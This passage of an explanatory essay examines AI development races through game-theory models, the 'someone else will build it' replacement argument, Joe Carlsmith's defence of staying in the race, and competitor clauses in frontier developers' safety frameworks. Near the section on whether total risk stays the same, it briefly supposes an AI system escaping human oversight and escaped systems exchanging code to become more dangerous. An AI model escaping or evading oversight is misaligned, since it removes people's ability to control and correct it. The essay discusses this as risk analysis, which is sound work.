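| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

Two companies can thus end up accepting a 42% chance of a catastrophe, even though they fear it far more than they want to win. The outcome can be even worse, because a company gains nothing by keeping its restrictions if all the others have dropped all of theirs.

Adding companies to a race makes it more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice* but safer in Polborn's model. In the earlier model, a team's own risk matters only if it wins. With more teams, it is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being reckless. In Polborn's model, a company's recklessness can destroy it whether or not it would have won, and that danger doesn't shrink as rivals join. But with more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat them all, so the company gains less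 by being reckless. Merging AI companies could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, and a merger that left just two would be the worst case in Polborn's model.

Two companies in the more decisive contest would both prefer a rule that kept the risk at 1%. On a scale where winning is worth 0.1 and a catastrophe −1, each would expect 0.04 under the rule, compared with −0.39 at the 42% risk. But if one company broke the rule by making its product 10% stronger, it would roughly double its expected value to 0.08 while raising the risk by only 0.1 percentage points (if risk increases in proportion to strength). Its rival would then have the same reason to go a little further, and so on until the risk reached 42%.

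### Whether a large enough loss ends the race

A disaster would hurt the companies too, so one might expect them to stop racing once the possible loss is large enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues this about two states competing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The calculation also works for two companies.

Each side either races or pauses. There is a 15% chance of disaster if the winner raced and none if it paused. A safe win is worth 1. The table gives each side's expected value when the two are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a racing side beats a pausing one 82% of the time.

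| Loss from a disaster | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When the loss is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the loss is 5, each company does best by matching its rival, which makes this a coordination problem. When the loss is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The thresholds between these cases are losses of about 1.6 and 8.9. If the loser still got 0.3 from a rival's safe win, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

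In all three cases, both sides would prefer that both pause. Either side would gain by continuing while the other paused only in the first case, and then by only 0.07.

When one company is ahead of the other, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. With a loss of 2, the leader would pause and the weaker company would race to catch up.

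*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the same group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, gives a less formal version of the paper's argument. It says that a moratorium becomes stable when the expected payoff of racing turns negative, which can't be quite right. When the loss is 5 and both sides race, each expects −0.33, but a side that paused alone would expect even less, −0.43.

The result also depends on what "pause" means. In this model, a side that pauses behaves like a company that develops AI slowly and carefully. It still has an 18% chance of beating a racing rival, and if it does, there is no disaster. A company that really stopped would have no chance of winning, and the risk of disaster would be 15% whether it stopped or raced. It would therefore do better by racing, however large the loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that the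 shared loss cancels out when each player compares its options.

A complete halt by both sides could still be stable. If the rival has stopped for good and a halt is worth 0, going ahead alone is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the loss, which is negative when the loss is above about 5.7. A large enough loss can therefore give a company a selfish reason to join a halt, but not to start one that nobody else will follow.

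According to the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, current investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still expect racing to be worth the possible loss. The Chair also argues that governments and the public see the danger as increasing, and cites expert statements, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether anyone thinks a disaster would be two times or ten times as bad as winning would be good.

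### When companies can respond to each other

In the models so far, each company chooses once. Real companies can watch each other and change speed, which might make restraint easier to maintain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. *Pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

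Suppose that racing increases a firm's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and reduces its rival's at 10%, that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If two firms start level with each other and with safety, and both pace forever, each is worth 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, each is worth 12.5 times its current annual profit with a yearly disaster rate of 3%, but only 8.3 times with a rate of 7%.

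When the rate is below 5%, two firms that respond only to the current state of the race can't keep pacing forever, because each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Between 5% and 10%, it is stable for both to pace or for both to race. Above 10%, pacing can still be stable, but constant racing can't, because a firm can gain from a brief slowdown even if its rival never slows down.

In the middle range, the value of slowing down depends on what the rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead slows down for a while, but its rival keeps racing. This lowers the firm's expected value by about 1.5%, so it does better to race from the start. If the rival would instead pace once it had caught up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety.

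A firm has reason to keep an agreement because its rival may start racing too if it doesn't. At a 7% disaster rate, a firm that broke the agreement would be worth 14.3 times its annual profit if its rival never reacted, but only 8.3 times if the rival reacted immediately. On these figures, secretly building better models would pay only if the rival took more than about 4.7 years to notice. If the disaster rate were 5.5%, a one-year delay would be enough.

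Information about rivals therefore makes firms safer in this model, although it made teams more reckless in *Racing to the Precipice*. Teams in that paper could only cut their own safety when they saw a rival close behind, whereas a firm in this model can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and the rival knows this in advance. Companies that can't respond in time may gain little safety from knowing more about each other.

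With a disaster rate of 3%, each firm prefers that both race, so racing passes both tests when judged by private value. The same was true of the risk taken by the laboratories whose accidents mostly harmed outsiders. The firms count only the loss of their own future profits, and that loss would be the same whether the disaster bankrupted them or killed everyone.

### Racing without a reason to race

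We can use a model to predict what companies would do if they had certain incentives, but the speed of AI companies doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that they may be making a mistake. She compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies pull in theirs. Each horse might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling theirs in gives a city no reason to think its own contains treasure.

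People use the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments work only if racing is the best selfish choice for each company. If companies have misjudged their interests, showing them the mistake could slow them down without any agreement.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A report from RAND, an American research organization, is more pessimistic. It predicts that incentives will favour faster development until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Both could be right if the loss from a disaster is moderately large, as in the second row of the table for the two states. Racing is then a poor choice for both sides together but still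 the best reply to a rival that races.

The dispute is partly about numbers. The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom.

How much a company would lose by cooperating alone also matters. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they all gain a lot by cooperating, each loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, each gains little by not cooperating when the others do, and they would all lose a lot if nobody cooperated.

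The last condition seems to hold in 2026, at least in the companies' own opinion. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several leading American AI firms have publicly supported slowing frontier development, which also suggests that they expect to gain something by cooperating. But if they believe being first is extremely valuable, a company may lose a great deal by slowing down alone and gain as much by speeding up alone. Trust is harder to judge. Companies often have internal models more capable than the ones they have released, so a rival can't easily check whether they have slowed down. Letting outsiders inspect those models would make trust less necessary, because a company that broke an agreement would have less time to build a lead before the others found out.

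## Judging the argument that someone else will build it anyway

Companies in a race often defend themselves by pointing to their rivals. This is the *replacement argument*, the claim that an action is justifiable because someone else, perhaps someone worse, would otherwise do it. For a frontier developer it runs roughly like this:

1. If this company doesn't build the dangerous system, another will.
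2. The other company's system would be at least as dangerous.
3. The company has no better option, such as stopping and persuading others to stop.
4. An action is permissible if no available alternative would have better results.

So the company may build the system.

Philosophers have argued mostly about the last premise, which is the single-act test with everyone's interests counted. The other three premises are predictions, and an AI company's case depends on them just as much.

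### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job will exist whether or not George takes it, and that the next candidate would pursue the research with much more zeal.

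On the single-act test, George should accept the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he blamed the idea of *negative responsibility*, that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George may have built his life around his opposition to these weapons. If he has to set that commitment aside because a keener chemist would otherwise take the job, other people's aims determine what he does, and Williams considered that an attack on George's integrity.

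Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, though he found this far from obvious. He pointed out that the villagers have no reason to care about Jim's integrity, while George's wife has some reason to care about George's.

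An AI company that says it is racing to prevent something worse is claiming to be in Jim's position. But the villagers are begging Jim to accept, while nobody has asked the people whom the company puts at risk. The company's work also helps to create the danger, as George's would. Williams says that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Similarly, if the company stopped and its rivals carried on, they would be doing so by choice.

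### Side effects of refusing

Jonathan Glover answered Williams in the 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He discusses a scientist who works on chemical weapons because someone else would if he didn't. Glover notes that if this excuse is good enough, it also covers hired killers and police torturers, since somebody can always be found for those jobs. Still, he thinks consequences determine whether such work is wrong. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, Glover holds that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

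Glover rejects the universalization test as an answer to this argument. He accepts much of Lyons's objection, and adds that a nuclear power that ignored how others would react might disarm alone and be annihilated. He argues instead that the scientist's choice has other effects. Someone who refuses the job can look for more useful research, whereas the candidate who takes it instead probably wasn't choosing jobs for their social value. Colleagues may take notice of a refusal on principle, and the scientist who refused can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job to do it badly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard to keep that habit out of the rest of his life.

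There may also be what Glover calls a *spiral*, where the number of people who do something affects how many others do it, as in a run on a currency. But he admits that side effects don't always decide whether someone should take the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take it.

Glover is less impressed by appeals to integrity. He calls the refusal to take part the *Solzhenitsyn principle*, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer because someone refuses to do wrong himself. He considers Jim, who can save nineteen people by shooting one. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover thinks we would see an admirable trait that influenced him too strongly. If Jim explained that he had read an article by Bernard Williams and wanted to keep his integrity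 rather than save nineteen lives, we would think he cared too much about his own virtue.

Williams's objection is hard to apply to a company, which has no life to build around a commitment. Glover's point about side effects applies better to a company than to George. Williams thought George's position wasn't public enough to set a precedent, but people would notice if a frontier developer stopped. A company can also redirect far more money and talent than one chemist can.

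Fairness matters here too. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to stay at home on election day, because that doesn't make it harder for anyone else to vote. The lecture notes from Pomona College include the reply that unfairness can be bad even if it burdens nobody. This disagreement doesn't matter for an AI company that races while others hold back, because its racing makes it harder for them to hold back.

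### How much the third developer adds

A commenter on Krueger's post about marginal risk put numbers on the replacement argument. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made the system safe, in which case it prevents later disasters. Otherwise everyone dies. So:

chance of doom = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^*n*), where *n* is the number of developers

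| Developers | Chance that anyone builds it | Chance of doom | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points, but the whole 89.28% would disappear if none of them built the system.

Krueger had suggested that, with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total, or about 30 points here. He accepted that this estimate was too simple but added that it is more accurate when the risks are smaller. This is true if every system is a separate danger, since three independent risks of 1% make a total of 2.97%, of which the last adds 0.98 points. But in the commenter's example only the first system matters, so the third developer adds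 little risk because somebody else would almost certainly have built one. If each developer had only a 10% chance of succeeding, the third would account for 7.3 points of a 24.4% total. The low figure of 2.88 points therefore depends on assuming that others will build the system anyway, so it can't be used as evidence that they will.

Krueger's main objections don't depend on this arithmetic. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that many people would accept it from someone who puts everyone's life at risk. He also thinks the excuse discourages cooperation, when companies should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. He objects more to making marginal risk an accepted standard than to any one company's choice. Such a standard would be easy to get around. A company that finds a 4-point increase too large could take four steps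 of 1 point, each measured from where the last one ended. If ten companies each added 1 point a month, the total risk would rise by 10 points a month, although no company had taken a large step.

Another commenter replied that people who work on advanced AI justify it by their belief that they are improving the odds, rather than by claiming to add only a little risk. To adapt the example, suppose the third developer is more careful than the other two, and all three are equally likely to be first. If it has a 30% chance of making its system safe, its joining lowers the chance of doom from 86.4% to 82.7%. Joining lowers the risk only if its chance of success is above about 19%, nearly twice that of its rivals, because joining also makes it more likely that somebody builds the system at all.

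### When everyone's systems share the same flaw

Krueger also points out that developers use similar technology, so their failures are probably correlated. Suppose that three companies will all release a system, that each system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that releasing a system first does not prevent any catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the total risk is 27.1%, of which the third company adds 8.1 percentage points. If all the systems share one possible flaw, so that either all fail or none do, the total is 10% however many companies take part, so each company adds nothing to the risk from the other two.

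Correlation between the systems' failures lowers the total risk but gives every company a better excuse for building its own. It also weakens a company's claim to be safer than a rival, because if the danger comes mainly from a technique that everybody uses, a careful company will fail in much the same circumstances as a careless one. A company therefore can't rely heavily on both the argument that it adds no risk because all such systems share the same flaws and the argument that the world is better off with its system than with a rival's.

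### When each company thinks it is the safer one

Suppose two companies are equally likely to be first, and the first system decides what happens. Each believes that its own system would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that its rival's would have a 30% chance. If a company drops out, it expects a risk of 30%. If it stays, it expects the average of the two, 22.5%. Both therefore stay, each believing that its decision makes the world safer.

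The two companies can't both be right. If the first company's estimates are correct, the second should leave, which would cut the risk to 15%. If the second company's are correct, the first should leave. If the truth is somewhere in between and each has a risk of 22.5%, neither makes the world safer by staying.

Competition can make this worse. If hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the risk of whichever system comes first, each company now expects a 27.5% risk if it stays and still expects 30% if it leaves, so it stays. But if the companies are in fact equally careful, either one could have lowered the risk from 27.5% to 22.5% by leaving.

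Each company knows more about its own precautions than about its rival's, but each also has a motive to think well of itself. Once a company learns that its rival also considers itself the safer of the two, it needs a reason to trust its own judgment that the rival couldn't also give. An outside assessor with access to both companies might provide one. Without such a reason, the 15-point difference is a weak basis for a decision about everyone's lives.

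To lower the total risk, even a company that really is safer has to build its system first and then keep its rival's system from doing harm. If the rival still releases its system and the failures are independent, the total risk is 40.5%, compared with 30% if the safer company had never taken part.

### Carlsmith's defence of staying in

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a more guarded version of the argument in November 2025, when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He speaks only for himself, and he is harsher about the AI industry than many of its critics are.

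Carlsmith thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could well be the company that does it. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have less capable AIs solve the problem in time. He doesn't think medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk, probably not even for someone entirely selfish, who would benefit more from a delay of a few years. He believes the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might build it instead. He adds that people can misuse this reasoning, for example when they mainly want to be involved.

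He wants governments and companies to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, although he worries that a badly designed ban could concentrate power. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down alone in the world as it is. He considers the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. He answers that some current and potential competitors have said things that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't get them to hold back by holding back itself.

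Carlsmith also accepts limits on this defence. He thinks Anthropic should support efforts to restrain everyone and watch closely how much danger its own work adds. He also thinks a time may come when it should drop out alone and turn to advocacy and published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

### Rivals who won't stop

Determined rivals won't follow a rule of stopping, but the remaining companies can still do as Regan advises and cooperate with whoever is willing.

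Carlsmith doesn't rest his case on AI's ordinary benefits, so one can test it on risk alone. Suppose that one of the three developers in the commenter's example will never stop, but the other two would each stop if the other did. If only one of them stops, the chance of doom falls from 89.3% to 86.4%. If both stop, it falls to 72%. One developer's refusal to stop is therefore a poor reason for the other two to continue. If two of the three will never stop, the third can lower the chance of doom by only 2.88 percentage points.

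The chance of safety needed to justify going ahead also rises with the number of companies that could stop together. One developer facing two ordinary rivals needed about a 19% chance of making its system safe before its presence helped. Two developers deciding together, with one rival who won't stop, would each need about a 36% chance to do better by racing than by both stopping. If all three could stop together, only certain safety would justify going ahead by this calculation.

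So it matters a lot which rivals are really defiant. Carlsmith infers this from what they have said about their beliefs, values and intentions. But until someone stops, a company that would stop if the others did can look just like one that never would. The heads of several AI firms have since expressed support for slowing down. They may not mean it, but their statements are a reason to test their willingness with a concrete offer before assuming they would refuse.

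A rival that keeps building also has to be good enough to replace the companies that stop. Otherwise, someone else may still build advanced AI, but later. One critic guesses that it would take five to ten years longer if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, because most other developers copy their methods. Even a much shorter delay could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer.

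Whether a company may try to lead is a separate question. Anthropic argued early on that it should build large models because some safety research is impossible without them, so it needed models reasonably close to the state of the art. This argument supports staying near the front but gives little support for releasing a model more capable than anyone else's.

The best argument for leading is that the careful company should get there first. Suppose that the developer with a 30% chance of making its system safe hurries, and becomes as likely to be first as its two rivals combined. The chance of doom then falls from 82.7% to 79.4%. But if hurrying reduces its chance of making the system safe to below about 23%, doom becomes more likely than if it had not hurried. A lead could also give the company time for precautions, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*, but only if the company uses the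 time that way. A developer that releases a better model as soon as it has one puts pressure on its rivals without using that time.

### Whether replacement can excuse endangering people

Some critics reject the comparison between companies. They say that if several people are planning to murder Bob, nobody else may join in with a method that is slightly less likely to kill him. They think racing to build a machine that might cause human extinction is the same kind of act, and that the fact that others are racing doesn't excuse it. Critics can hold this view and still think consequences matter, because people whose estimates may be wrong can get better results by following a rule.

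Their opponents answer that Bob lives if nobody murders him, whereas everyone may die even if one company stops. They instead compare the company to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. But a surgeon normally has the patient's consent and doesn't cause the illness, while the danger here comes from companies like this one, many of which justify their work in the same way. The critics also compare a company that calls advanced AI inevitable to a general who calls war inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting one.

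An absolute rule against racing can also do harm. Suppose a company knew that its rivals wouldn't stop, that its own system would be first, and that being first would cut the risk of extinction from 30% to 15%. Forbidding it to go ahead would leave the risk twice as high, which few people would find easy to accept. But no company knows these things, and the rule may be the better guide for people who are likely to believe them falsely.

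Defenders of continuing to build AI also point to what a careful company can do as a leading developer. Carlsmith lists safety research on the most capable models, setting good standards for the industry, publishing evidence of danger, and arguing for regulation and pauses. These are real benefits, and he thinks they make Anthropic good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

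How much these benefits count depends on what the company does when they become expensive. Research that also improves its products costs it little, but supporting a law that would slow it down could cost it a great deal. Anthropic publicly objected to parts of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, partly because it thought the fines threatened smaller companies. The bill's author replied that the bill applied only to developers who spend more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs. Even if Anthropic had some reasonable concerns about the bill, one can still conclude that political influence isn't automatically a point in a company's favour. Carlsmith himself distrusts any defence of Anthropic that relies on it doing good things at a crippling commercial cost.

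Critics argue that if a company stopped, giving up a business worth billions because it feared causing human extinction, the public and other companies' employees would take the danger much more seriously. Others expect that its competitors would take its customers. No company has tried this, so both predictions are guesses, but a company that leaves this possible effect out of its decision has assumed that it has no better option than continuing.

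### Taking a job at a frontier developer

An employee faces a different choice from the company. Carlsmith thinks that even if Anthropic were bad for the world on balance, that wouldn't settle whether he should work there. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company is probably harmful. But one person's work can have a different effect, and he believes some people do good safety work at companies he trusts less than Anthropic.

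The replacement argument is often more plausible for an employee than for a company, since a well-paid job rarely stays empty. But it reduces the good attributable to an employee as well as the harm. If the next candidate would do 90% as well, a safety researcher adds only a tenth of what her work achieves. If someone defends work that makes models more powerful by saying "they would have hired another engineer anyway", the same reasoning applies to work that makes them safer, unless good safety researchers are harder to replace. Some employees are exceptions, for better or worse, because a few people with an unpopular idea can change what a whole company builds.

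The side effects Glover describes apply almost unchanged to Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic. Carlsmith says most of his doubts are about whether he could do more good elsewhere. Anthropic hired him knowing what he thinks, so he doesn't need to deceive anyone, as a weapons scientist who worked slowly on purpose would. But outsiders may take his joining as an endorsement, which is partly why he published his disagreements. Under his agreement with the company, he needs its approval to write about his work there but not to write about AI in general.

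If every safety-minded researcher joined a frontier developer, few independent experts would be left to check its claims, but if none joined, the companies would make their decisions without them. As with vaccination, the best number is probably somewhere in between, so a researcher deciding whether to join would be misled by asking what would happen if everyone made the same choice. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of these researchers, and accepts that he is adding to the problem.

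Money is harder to deal with, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which could lose much of their value if the company slowed down or left the race. Critics asked why someone who helps to shape a model's behaviour should hold any. One Anthropic employee replied that the shares had almost no effect on his judgment compared with his friends, his status and his wish to keep a good job. Another commenter pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security. He plans to reconsider if his role changes, and is trying to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave.

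## Judging safety policies that depend on competitors

A frontier developer can write the replacement argument into its *safety framework*, the policy it publishes on which risks it will accept and which safeguards it will use. Some frameworks contain what one could call a *competitor clause*, which lets the developer do less to prevent harm if its rivals do less.

By October 2025, thirteen developers had published safety frameworks, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the British research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six of these frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues accept the general idea of marginal risk, and think it makes sense to compare a new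 model with what people can do without AI or with the company's own previous model. But using a competitor as the baseline is much less common in other industries. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it may lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

### Reading a competitor clause

Judging such a clause requires knowing its baseline, what triggers it, what the company may then relax, and who checks that the trigger has occurred. The next question is what would happen if every company adopted the clause. The table covers the first three points for the clauses in force in October 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its clause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed theirs.

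| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Another developer's model | Another developer's model | Publicly available models |
| Trigger | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival has a model with high or critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Its own model can do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
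| What it may relax | The safeguards it requires of itself | Its safeguards in that area, if they stay stronger than the rival's | The security level of the model |

Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can get an equally capable one elsewhere. The February 2025 version was much broader. In it, the company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025.

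OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It has to confirm the trigger rigorously, announce publicly that it is changing its safeguards, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

Meta counts a model as critically dangerous only if some catastrophe wouldn't happen without that model. Taken literally, this test would allow two companies with equally dangerous models to each conclude that its own doesn't qualify, much as either of Parfit's two gunmen could say that his shot made no difference. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

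As for who checks, the companies don't explain in their frameworks how they would assess a rival's models or safeguards.

### Whether the total risk stays the same

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that their own restraint achieves little once a rival has released something dangerous. This is the single-act test with the rival's release taken as given. According to Williams and colleagues, a company would have to establish three things before relying on this argument: that the rival's model has passed the danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

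All three are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had passed the threshold for stricter protections. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do, and may keep some safeguards secret. Other safeguards may not show in a model's behaviour, or may work just as well by a different method. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will relax its own too soon, and it has a commercial motive to make both mistakes.

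Even if the company gets the first two right, the total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if would-be attackers know about the rival's unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers would know about the rival's model or switch easily. They also think it unlikely that attackers would gain nothing from using both, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model but only 300 would find the rival's and switch to it. If a better-known company then drops its safeguards, the number who get help could rise to 1,000.

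The number of accidents a model causes depends on how many people use it. Suppose a model with weak safeguards and 100 million users seriously harms one user in a million each year, or 100 people. A safer model with 400 million users harms one in five million, or 80 people. If the safer model's maker lowers its safeguards to match, that model will harm 400 people a year and the total will rise from 180 to 500, although neither model will be riskier per user than the first one already was.

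The case is weakest for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight. If one model has a 1% risk of escaping, a second could nearly double the total risk, and escaped systems might make each other more dangerous by exchanging code. The second model would add less risk if both had the same flaw, but a company would need evidence of that before it relaxed its policy.

### How one company can lower everyone's standards

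Suppose every company has a competitor clause and starts with strong safeguards. Nothing triggers any of the clauses, so the result is as good as if each company had promised to keep its safeguards whatever happened. But as Parfit's variations on pacifism showed, a conditional rule can look harmless while everyone follows it and have terrible results once somebody doesn't.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could then fall. In a sudden collapse, one company abandons its safeguards and many others lower theirs at the same time to avoid falling behind competitors, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In a gradual decline, each company makes small reductions that look harmless by themselves, and nobody notices the total risk they add. Krueger worried about this gradual decline when he objected to marginal risk as an accepted standard.

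OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's offers some protection against both, but less if companies misjudge each other's safeguards. Suppose two companies each have safeguards that rate 80 on some scale. Each underestimates the other's by 5 points and is content to be 1 point above its estimate. The first estimates the second's safeguards at 75 and drops to 76. The second then estimates the first's at 71 and drops to 72. After ten such moves, one company is at 40 and the other at 44, although neither meant to be less careful than its rival.

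A court might also reject a company's argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. An AI company that lowered its safeguards because of a competitor could be in a particularly weak position, because its earlier safeguards would show that it had foreseen the danger.

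### Anthropic's change of policy

In the first version of its framework, from September 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it added the broader clause in the table. If Anthropic used that clause, it would have to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

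The main promise stayed in place throughout. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this promise with a list of what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and a list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic explains why in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

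Anthropic also says that its earlier policy ignored whether other developers would do the same, which isn't quite right given the clause it added in 2024. The biggest change was to the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop unless it invoked an exception, whereas under the new one it may continue unless a condition for delay applies.

The two lists are similar for the less extreme dangers. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the standard it recommends to everyone. The lists differ more for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that nobody, including the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, could use or steal it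 to cause one. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, get better at finding holes in its safeguards, and publish reports that outsiders review. This work is useful, but a company could do all of it and still be unable to make the recommended argument.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic makes two promises to delay. Both concern models it calls *highly capable*, meaning that they could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or are associated with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

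First, if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival has if it could adopt it at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

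Neither promise to delay applies when a rival is both close and careless. Anthropic presumably left this case out on purpose, since it led the company to rewrite the policy. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic lacks the evidence to tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Some of the new reporting rules address objections to marginal risk. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This makes it harder to hide a growing total risk behind a series of small increases. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and list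 what the company has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve a report, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too.

That gives the decision to more people, but all of them are part of Anthropic's own governance. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases.

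### A conditional rule or an exemption

It isn't necessarily hypocritical to recommend a rule for everyone but decline to follow it alone. Schelling's hockey players could want the league to require helmets and still play without them until it did. Anthropic could similarly believe that a law requiring every developer to prove its models safe would help, but that meeting this standard alone would only let a worse developer take the lead. Whether Anthropic would be right depends on the same predictions as any replacement argument.

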